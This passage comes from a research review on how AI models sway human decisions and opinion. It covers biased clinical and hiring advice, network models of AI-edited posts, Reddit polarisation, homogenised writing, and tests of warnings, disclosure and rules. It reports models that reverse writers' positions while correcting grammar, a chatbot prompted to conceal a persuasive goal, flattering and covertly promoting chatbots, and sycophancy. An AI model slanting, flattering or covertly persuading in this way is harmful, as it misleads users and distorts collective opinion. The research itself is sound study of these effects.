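The flag warning of violence carried the same information as the instruction to call the police, because participants were meant to call only for potentially violent men, but it left the decision to them. The figures on race and religion alone don't prove that flags are safe, because the 95 per cent interval for clinicians and Black men (0.76 to 1.65) includes the disparity found with instructions. How closely people followed the advice is clearer evidence. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled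 the odds that a clinician would do so (2.82, interval 1.81 to 4.4), while its flag had no detectable effect (0.87, interval 0.57 to 1.33).

Advice from the unbiased model also had less effect as a flag than as an instruction. An instruction multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74 among clinicians and 2.87 among non-clinicians. A flag multiplied them by 1.57 among clinicians and had no detectable effect on non-clinicians. A hospital that switched from instructions to flags would gain protection against a biased model but lose some of the benefit of an unbiased one.

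### What a human reviewer can catch

Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on human reviewers to notice when a machine is wrong and overrule it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

A recruiter may see nothing wrong with a single biased hiring recommendation. A shortlist of two white men from four equally good candidates is defensible, and each participant in the screening experiment saw severely biased advice only once. The bias appears when someone counts recommendations over hundreds of shortlists, which a recruiter with four minutes and five CVs cannot do. Detecting it requires an audit of the model's recommendations as a whole, even if staff check each one carefully.

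Review should work better against errors that are visible in individual cases, like those in the tissue task, but many participants in that task noticed the AI's mistakes and still followed some of them. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's is a sensible precaution. Glickman and Sharot's participants did this and kept their own answer in two-thirds of disagreements. But their first answers drifted, so the precaution may weaken the longer someone works with the same system.

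Agreement between staff and software is therefore poor evidence that the software is fair. An employer who finds that recruiters accept nearly all of a model's recommendations may conclude that the recommendations are good, when the recruiters are partly repeating them. If the firm then trains the next version on the recruiters' decisions, it completes the feedback loop that Glickman and Sharot describe. If ten employers share one screening model, human reviewers will restore little variety to their decisions unless the reviewers often disagree with the model.

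Human review still has some value, since people softened the most extreme advice about applicants and clinicians ignored a biased flag. The effect of the AI also depends on how fair people are without it. Participants in the hiring and emergency experiments treated the groups about equally without advice, which makes the biased AI look purely harmful. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race or religion may not have triggered people's hidden biases. In a field experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues, CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Where recruiters are that prejudiced, following a fair model would help Black applicants.

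An employer can find out what its reviewers contribute by hiding the recommendations from some of them at random and comparing whom they choose.

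## Whether small individual shifts add up across a population

A biased recommendation affects the applicants on one shortlist, whereas a biased post on a social network reaches people who go on to write their own posts, so its influence can spread to people who have never used the model. Small shifts could add up and move average opinion if most models lean the same way, or cancel out if models lean in different directions. If each model adapts to its user, average opinion could stay the same while liberals and conservatives move further apart.

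Most of the evidence on these outcomes comes from mathematical models and simulations, along with a few large collections of real posts.

### Edits that lean one way

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from five families to polish people's writing on 13 contested topics. On some topics the models improved real posts from Twitter (now X), and on others they turned one-sentence arguments from the web into posts. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical texts from both sides. This method identified the correct side for about 87 per cent of the original posts and 90 per cent of the arguments.

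The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, because a writer would probably reject them. In the remaining edits, Google's Gemma 3 12B still made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion, the reality of climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns, perhaps because companies train them on much the same text.

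A model that helps both Clinton and Trump is not simply favouring one party. A cheerful tone may explain part of the effect, since an upbeat rewrite of a complaint about a candidate can read as support. But it doesn't explain why Gemma turned so many arguments for the death penalty into posts against it. The table shows how often Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the writer's position.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT: for to against | GPT: against to for |
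|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 61% | 0.9% | 19% |
| Reality of climate change | 6% | 57% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.6% |

GPT reversed far fewer posts, but on three of the four topics its reversals mostly went in the same direction as Gemma's. Some apparent reversals may be scoring errors, especially on feminism, where the method scored only 82 per cent of the original posts correctly. No human readers checked how the edited posts came across.

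### How a network can multiply one edit

To work out what such edits could do to collective opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It belongs to opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people repeatedly compromise between the opinion they started with and the opinions they see around them. With an AI editor added, person *i* updates their opinion in each round by the rule

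*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *s*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

- *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the person's opinion in round *t*, from 0 to 1, and *x*ᵢ(0) is their starting opinion.
- *s*ᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they give to that starting opinion.
- *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of their attention that goes to person *j*. The shares add up to 1, and Σⱼ means adding up over everyone they read.
- *f* is the AI step. It turns the opinion *x* that a writer holds into the opinion *f*(*x*) that readers see.

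Without the editor, *f*(*x*) is just *x*, and readers see what each writer thinks.

The simplest editor moves every post part of the way towards a fixed opinion *v*:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*.

Here *m* is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps. Suppose everyone starts at *x* = 0.5 and has the same stubbornness, *s* = 0.2, while the editor has *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8. One edit turns a post at 0.5 into a post at 0.53. After reading such posts, people move to

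0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524.

In the next round they write from 0.524, the editor raises their posts to about 0.552, and opinion moves to about 0.541. The steps shrink until opinion settles at a value *z* that the rule no longer changes:

*z* = *sx* + (1 − *s*)(*mz* + (1 − *m*)*v*).

Solving for the total shift gives

*z* − *x* = [(1 − *s*) / (1 − (1 − *s*)*m*)] × (1 − *m*)(*v* − *x*).

The last part, (1 − *m*)(*v* − *x*), is the shift from one edit, which is 0.03 here. The fraction in square brackets is the network's multiplier. Here it is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86, so opinion ends up about 0.086 higher. If *s* is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4 / 0.64, or about 0.63, so the network reduces the effect of the edit.

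| Stubbornness *s* | Multiplier | Final shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.086 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.039 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.007 |

With this editor, the network amplifies the edit only if people's stubbornness, *s*, is below about 0.47. The researchers chose values for *s* instead of measuring it. Other studies have tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on people, but not with AI-edited posts on a social network.

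The model also assumes that readers take an edited post as the writer's real opinion. A reader who discounts polished posts would behave like a more stubborn person. The editor shifts posts in the same direction every round, and the model includes no opposing influence, such as a newspaper or rival campaign. A round has no fixed length, so the model cannot predict whether a shift would take a week or ten years.

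If the platform removed the editor, people with *s* = 0.2 would lose a fifth of the remaining shift in each round and gradually return to 0.5. The model therefore describes continuing pressure on opinion, whereas the persuasion experiments mostly measured what remained after one conversation.

A network can also spread something useful. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, a 2025 paper, studied models that its researchers built to correct misperceptions.

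### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then applied their model to maps of real connections on Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter map has about 81,000 accounts and 1.8 million follower links. The researchers randomly assigned each account a starting opinion and a level of stubbornness, and based the editor on the changes Gemma had made to real texts. In the main simulations, 60 per cent of accounts used the editor for every post.

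On abortion, average opinion started on the "against" side and stayed there when nobody used the editor. As more accounts used it, the average moved in favour. The effect was strongest when people were less stubborn, and when opinion was almost evenly divided and the editor favoured the slightly smaller side. The largest shift was 8.9 times the average change that one round of edits would make to people's starting opinions.

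That figure is a maximum rather than a forecast. With the simple editor, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − *s*)/*s*, so reaching 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinion only about a tenth of the weight. Gemma's real edits were less regular than the simple editor's. They often made a post more emphatic as well as slanting it, which might push an evenly divided network to one side even if people gave their starting opinion more weight than that.

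### Changing what readers see

A platform can also place AI between a post and its reader. X's "Explain this post" button adds three claims as context without changing the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited this feature using 1,170 claims Grok generated about abortion posts. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it.

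The four guidelines in X's instructions affected the claims differently. Asking for relevant context produced more neutral claims, and asking for scientific evidence produced fewer of them. The line about "challenging mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 points of the 24-point gap in support between pro-life and pro-choice posts.

In the network model's terms, rewriting one line lets X change *f* for everyone who presses the button. An explanation may affect opinion less than an edited post would, because readers still see the original words and can disagree with the explanation. The audit measured Grok's claims, not their effect on readers. It used posts from 2016 and relied on another model, GPT-5.4, to judge which side each claim took.

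### When opposing leans cancel

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch compared the most widely used chatbots with tens of thousands of survey answers about politics and society. In an extract from his analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he reports that all of the chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. According to the news site Hvylya, Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts.

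The simple editor behaves similarly. If *v* lies near the middle, the editor moves a strongly conservative post to the left and a strongly liberal post to the right. This makes posts more alike, even if average opinion barely changes.

Opposing leans cancel completely only when they are closely balanced. Suppose half of all posts pass through an editor with *v* = 0.8 and half through one with *v* = 0.2. If everyone starts at 0.5 and reads the same mixture, opinion stays at 0.5. If the first editor handles three-quarters of the posts, the average pull is towards 0.65 and opinion rises by about 0.043, half the shift that editor would cause if it handled every post. An opposing editor with a minority of users can therefore reduce the shift without eliminating it. The editing experiment suggests that little cancellation may occur on some topics, since models from different companies tended to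 shift posts the same way.

### When personalised answers pull groups apart

Chatbots can also lean towards the user's own political views, as *AI Pandering* found when it tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users of differing politics. Whether this divides a population depends partly on which people use which chatbots.

Suppose half the population starts at 0.4 and half at 0.6, with *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.9 as before. A personalised editor pulls the first group's posts towards 0.2 and the second group's towards 0.8. If each group reads only its own posts, the groups settle at about 0.34 and 0.66, and the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.31. If everyone reads the same mixture of posts, the edits cancel and the groups settle at 0.48 and 0.52, as they would without an editor. Personalisation is therefore more divisive where people already read mostly posts from their own side.

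*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) explored the same question in 50,000 simulated group discussions, with language models playing both the people and the chatbot. A chatbot instructed to agree or disagree with a user had more influence when it had access to the user's profile. A neutral chatbot had more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, possibly because like-minded people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views.

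These simulated people can behave very differently from real ones. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) had 50 copies of a small Llama model debate four political topics. Opinions ran from −2 to 2, and up to ten copies always held position 2. With ten such copies, the other 40 moved by 1.5 to 1.9 points, while a Friedkin-Johnsen model with a stubbornness of 0.5 predicted 0.47.

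However, much of that movement may have come from Llama itself. On three of the four topics, the copies moved by 0.7 to 0.8 points when none of them held a fixed position. On climate change, adding two fixed copies slightly reduced the shift. A simulation of this kind can suggest ideas to test on people, but a model's own lean can look like social influence in the results. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) points out another weakness of earlier simulations of this kind, which gave all the agents the same personality.

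### Political comments on Reddit

The largest study of real political discussion found signs that people moved apart ideologically. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's biggest political forum. They scored each text from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices". They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the three months after, using the same months a year earlier as a control.

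After the release, comments by liberal users moved about 0.003 points further left, and comments by conservative users moved about as far to the right, relative to the control period. Because most comments score close to zero, this was enough to move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile.

The researchers attribute the division to sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to shift towards the position of the post they answered. This reinforced the shared view among people who already agreed and softened disagreement between opponents, but the reinforcement was stronger. The division was about four times as large among people who seldom commented, and their writing showed more signs of AI use.

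But the design allows another explanation. The researchers classified people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, and the control period began that September. Someone who happened to use one Democratic phrase in October 2021 could count as liberal, and their later comments would probably look more neutral. The control group would then drift towards the centre after November 2021 for statistical reasons alone. Subtracting that drift from the 2022 figures would make people appear to move apart even if they had not changed. The drift would be largest among people who seldom commented, because a single comment could decide their classification, and the researchers found the largest effect in this group. Their tests with other dates showed no earlier polarisation, but don't clearly rule this explanation out.

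The fall in hostility does not have the same problem, because the researchers did not sort people by hostility. But as Wang and colleagues stress, both results measure what people posted, not what they believed. The researchers also had to guess which comments involved AI from features such as length and predictability.

### Writing that becomes more alike

A model can also narrow the range of opinions that people express. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those with access used it lightly or not at all, and the rest relied on it to write much of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among people without access.

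This does not establish that the model made people neutral. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, although they found them less creative and less like their own voice, so people may keep using a tool they know misrepresents them.

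A second test avoided self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using comments from a human expert. The students had revised their own essays after the same comments, making small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

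Much of the shift in a common direction may be stylistic, because the measure of similarity is affected by wording as well as argument. For example, the models used fewer pronouns and more adjectives. The researchers did find that edits tended to make essays more supportive of self-driving cars, but they based this on their reading of examples.

Arguments also become more alike when models write without a human draft. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five leading models with 1,039 essays that people had written for debates in The New York Times. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human essays made a main argument that no other writer made, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' essays. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models' essays recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer trying to make everything sterile.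 Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religion, advertising or cultural differences.

The newspaper had invited its contributors, and editors usually look for writers who will disagree, so ordinary people might have produced less variety. But the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it. Asking the models for diverse answers helped, but a typical model still covered only about half of the human arguments. The models' usual answers were also milder. On questions with two clear sides, 63 per cent of them took a strong position, compared with 76 per cent of the human essays.

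If many people start from such drafts, unusual arguments could become harder to find even if the balance between supporters and opponents stays the same. However, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows mathematically that people who share an assistant may converge on one style or settle into separate styles, depending on how the assistant and its users adapt.

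AI-written opinions already feed into decisions in academic reviewing. About 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, appear to be AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of some 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences in paper quality cannot explain the gap. If the conference accepts papers partly by score, authors whose reviewers happen to use AI have an advantage, and the field's standards may shift without anyone deciding to change them.

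### How much text passes through a model

The effect on a population also depends on how much AI-written text people read. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from a sample of five million web pages that about 24 per cent contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6 per cent on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses. The estimates count pages, not visits, so the share of AI text in what people read could be lower.

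On LinkedIn, AI-assisted posts also attract slightly more attention. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, analysed nearly a million posts with a detector that scores AI use from 0 to 1. A post that scored 0.1 higher than another by the same author received about 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments, mostly because AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links. The association doesn't prove that AI caused the extra engagement, but if platforms promote posts that get more responses, AI-assisted posts could reach more readers than others.

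But few of those posts concern politics. Among the fifth of authors who used AI most, 1.6 per cent of posts were political, compared with 5.9 per cent among the fifth who used it least. Asking chatbots about politics directly is more common. In a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had sought political information from one.

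These figures are well below the 60 per cent of accounts that used the editor for every post in the main network simulations, although the two measure different activities. In the simple example with *s* = 0.2, if the editor changed only one post in ten and everyone read the same mixture, the final shift would fall from 0.086 to about 0.012.

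## Whether warnings, disclosure and rules reduce the influence

If biased output can spread from a model's users to the people who read their posts, it is easiest to stop at the users. Warnings are easy to add and leave people free to decide for themselves, but experiments have produced mixed results on whether they work. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that neither a warning before writing nor an explanation afterwards reduced the effect of their biased writing assistants. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) cut a chatbot's influence by 48 per cent with a few sentences. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that warnings made people trust a flattering chatbot less but did not reliably reduce its effect on them.

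### The wording and timing of the warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in their second experiment, which measured participants' opinions beforehand. They warned some participants before the task and debriefed others immediately after it, but both groups still moved towards the assistant's position. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman said in a Cornell statement that appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

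Accounts of the warning's wording differ. Naaman described telling people to be careful because the AI would be biased. Science News compares the message to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes a warning about misinformation. The wording matters because a writer looking for factual errors may find none in a one-sided suggestion about the death penalty and accept it with more confidence.

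The experiment could also have missed a partial benefit. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly between a control group, an unwarned group, a warned group and a debriefed group, each group had about 274 people. The margin of error for a comparison between two groups would then be about 0.17 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for earlier opinions. A warning that halved the assistant's effect would probably have been detected if the full effect was 0.4 standard deviations, but would usually have been missed if it was 0.2, as in 2023.

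Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers measured four attitudes and asked participants which of two housing charities should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of them were also told which side the model had been instructed to argue for.

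The warning reduced the shift in both experiments, although in the second the result for the general version narrowly missed statistical significance. Naming the model's side made no detectable difference. Across both experiments, the warnings cut the shift by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). This was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the models had not moved people very far.

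The percentage may even be too low, because some of the movement in the unwarned group would probably have happened without the model. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, whether or not anyone has tried to persuade them. Unless participants started near the middle, the model always argued against their first answer, so this shift went in the same direction as its arguments. A warning could not have prevented it.

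In a study of personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat participants' behaviour as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. The first group's banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second group's added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

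The two longer banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their wish to use it again by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on how far people thought they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the conflict. However, the experiment does not rule out a meaningful effect on people's belief that they were in the right. The researchers had registered 0.15 as the smallest reduction that would matter, and the intervals for both longer banners extended to about 0.2. The experiment also cannot show what share of the model's influence the banners removed, because everyone talked to the same flattering model. If flattery had raised people's sense of being right by 0.3, for example, the estimated reduction of 0.09 from the longest banner would be nearly a third of that increase.

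### Knowing that the source is an AI

Many laws and proposals require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. The evidence consistently indicates that this disclosure does not reduce persuasion. The shortest banner in Ibrahim's experiment had no detectable effect on any measure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 experiment with 1,601 Americans, found that policy messages moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points on average. Labels attributing the messages to an AI or to a human expert did not significantly change this effect, although nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

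*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared this kind of label with a fuller disclosure. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The results rule out the label changing this rise by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

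The label gave people almost no new information. Among those who saw no label, at least 98 per cent still said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. About 30 per cent of this group falsely remembered seeing a label. The result might be different for a social media post, where readers cannot easily tell who or what wrote the text.

A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions: the side it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other groups. They also thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative. Because they learned about the goal, the method and the concealment together, it is unclear which of these made them more resistant.

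### Noticing a bias and understanding how AI can mislead

People who notice that a model is biased may still not know how to resist its influence. In Fisher's experiment, participants who noticed the slant were not clearly protected from it, though those who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected. *AI Watchdog*, a 2026 paper on defences against manipulation in chatbots, reports a similar gap in five studies with 7,286 people. Training helped participants recognise emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

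*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested which warnings about bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. Each of the 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then argued against that belief. A general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts had no effect. A notice that ChatGPT's training data leaned against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 23 per cent. Adding facts and a photograph that linked OpenAI's chief executive to the other party brought the reduction to 28 per cent.

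The general notice in this study resembles Orchinik and Rand's general warning, but only their warning reduced persuasion. One difference is that DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as a fault that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that someone had told the model to manipulate people. People may discount an argument more when they suspect a motive than when they expect an occasional error. This could also partly explain why the warning in the co-writing experiment failed, if it resembled the usual notice about mistakes.

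### When there is an argument to resist

People can know about an adviser's motive and still follow the advice, so motive cannot be the whole explanation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. When they also warned people about the promotion and labelled each promoted book "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still did.

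That fall could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so halving the chatbot's influence would have required a fall of about 20 points, which is outside that interval. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this disclosure worked less well than the best warnings about political persuasion.

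| Experiment | Message to users | When they saw it | Outcome | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Before or after writing | Opinion on an issue | None detected |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may validate you when you are wrong | Throughout | Belief that one is right, willingness to repair a conflict | No reliable reduction |
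| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, with labels on each | Before and throughout | Choice of book | No reliable reduction |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | Before | Belief about economics | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The training data lean against your party | Before | Belief about economics | Cut by 23 to 28% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | Before and throughout | Support for a policy | None detected |
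| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI, and these are its instructions | Before, with the AI label throughout | Support for a policy | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | People can instruct AI to persuade, and it may be selective | Before | Political attitudes, choice of charity | Cut by about half |

Every warning that worked prepared people for an open argument. A person who reads a chatbot's case for a policy can see which claims to question, and a warning gives them a reason to question them. The transcripts support this explanation. Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who knew the chatbot's instructions did not leave early, and they sent slightly more messages than the control group.

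A writing assistant doesn't present the writer with an argument to rebut. Its suggestions continue the writer's own sentence, and Bhat and colleagues found that writers feel in control of the result. If the assistant works by directing attention to some arguments and away from others, a warning would not supply the arguments that the writer never thought of. A flattering chatbot is hard to resist because it agrees with the user, who has nothing to argue against. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that people who saw their banners felt just as understood and cared for, and that people tend to think a general warning applies to others. In the shopping experiment, participants wanted a recommendation and probably had no earlier opinion of the book to defend.

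If people resist because a chatbot contradicts them, disclosure should help most when they start out opposed to its position, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign of this. Noticing that the chatbot is arguing for a position may therefore matter more than disagreeing with it. The experiments also differ in their models, participants and measures, and the pattern was noticed only after the results were known. A direct test would give the same warning to people who debate a steered chatbot and to people who write with a steered assistant on the same topic.

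Timing is a less likely explanation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear beside the biased suggestions as people write. But Ibrahim's banner stayed on the screen throughout, and Salvi's labels appeared next to the promoted books. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people often ignored a warning that interrupted a task, and ignored it much less often when it came at a quieter moment.

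Science News reports that Naaman takes a different precaution by writing down his own thoughts before turning to AI. This precaution fits the evidence on how suggestions direct attention, although none of these experiments tested it.

### Warnings that also block accurate information

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had instructions to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold. The strongest warning made participants less likely to accept its corrections. Without a warning, 34 per cent gave up their misconception completely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22 per cent of those who received the strongest warning.

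A warning about ChatGPT's political lean did not have to be accurate to reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and told Democrats that it leaned right, choosing true facts to support each message. Both groups became harder to persuade. A politician could therefore weaken a chatbot's influence by calling it partisan, whether or not it is. If each party's supporters dismissed any chatbot that contradicted them, a chatbot's lean would do less harm, but its good evidence would also persuade fewer people.

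Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which suggests its effect was fairly specific. They have not yet tested whether the warning also weakens accurate persuasion, such as conversations that correct conspiracy theories.

All of these experiments used models instructed to persuade, flatter or promote. The most effective disclosure revealed those instructions, so it can't be used for a model that is biased without being instructed to persuade. Orchinik and Rand's general warning would still be true of such a model, but none of these experiments measured its effect in that case.

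### Models that disclose their own position

Pradhan and colleagues propose that a model should tell the user when its own position is shaping its advice, a disclosure that would fit unsteered models. They think this is technically possible because the position can be detected inside the open models before they generate any text, and because one model already discloses a view in a good share of its critical replies. They accept, citing Ibrahim's experiment, that disclosure will not neutralise the influence, but say it would let users see the influence and let others measure it.

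The second benefit is more certain. If a model regularly stated its position, auditors could count how often its positions favoured the same side and check whether its advice followed them. Users would also know that another adviser might answer differently.

Whether users would be less influenced is harder to predict. The disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study revealed a campaign's hidden purpose, while a statement such as "I lean towards cancelling student debt" reveals only an opinion. Some users might discount the advice that follows, while others might treat the opinion as an expert's verdict and give it more weight. The models that moved voters towards Biden in 2024 were instructed to share their own thoughts on the candidates' policies, so a model can be open about its view and still persuade people. Pradhan and colleagues did not test how people respond to disclosure.

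The disclosure must also be accurate, and what a model outputs about its own bias might not match how it behaves. A company could check by asking the model the same question many times, framed from each side. But only the company can examine the internal activity of a closed model, and it may not want to disclose that its model is biased. For a similar reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend that disclosures of purpose be binding and open to audit.

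Pradhan and colleagues also tried removing the influence. Their system used the probe's predictions to detect when a model disagreed with the user, and altered the model's activity only then. This moved the replies towards the user's view. The method could prevent a company's model from pulling millions of people towards one position, but it would do so by making the model more compliant. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague's fraud may be better off with an adviser who openly disagrees.

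### Neutrality in American government contracts

Rules can apply to the model or the company behind it, so they do not depend on users noticing anything. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models should be nonpartisan tools and should not contain intentional partisan judgements. The budget director's memorandum repeats both neutrality requirements.

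That memorandum, from December 2025, directs agencies to put the principles into contracts and to collect information from vendors about how their models work. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report that vendors would have to measure political bias. Under the order, vendors can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as system prompts or test results, and a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model. The policy was still taking effect in late 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Defense Department's contracting office sent its own instructions to acquisition leaders that October.

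The ban would mostly not cover an unintended lean, but the broader demand for nonpartisan tools could. Company and newspaper measurements differ widely, so whether a vendor passed would depend heavily on the test. Another gap is that a vendor could publish an instruction that names no side, as X did with its instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, and argue that it had neither encoded a partisan judgement nor hidden one.

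The rules also apply only to government purchases. They would indirectly affect the chatbots the public uses if companies decided that a separate government model was too much trouble to maintain.

### European rules on manipulation and systemic risk

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice must meet several conditions before the ban covers it:

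1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

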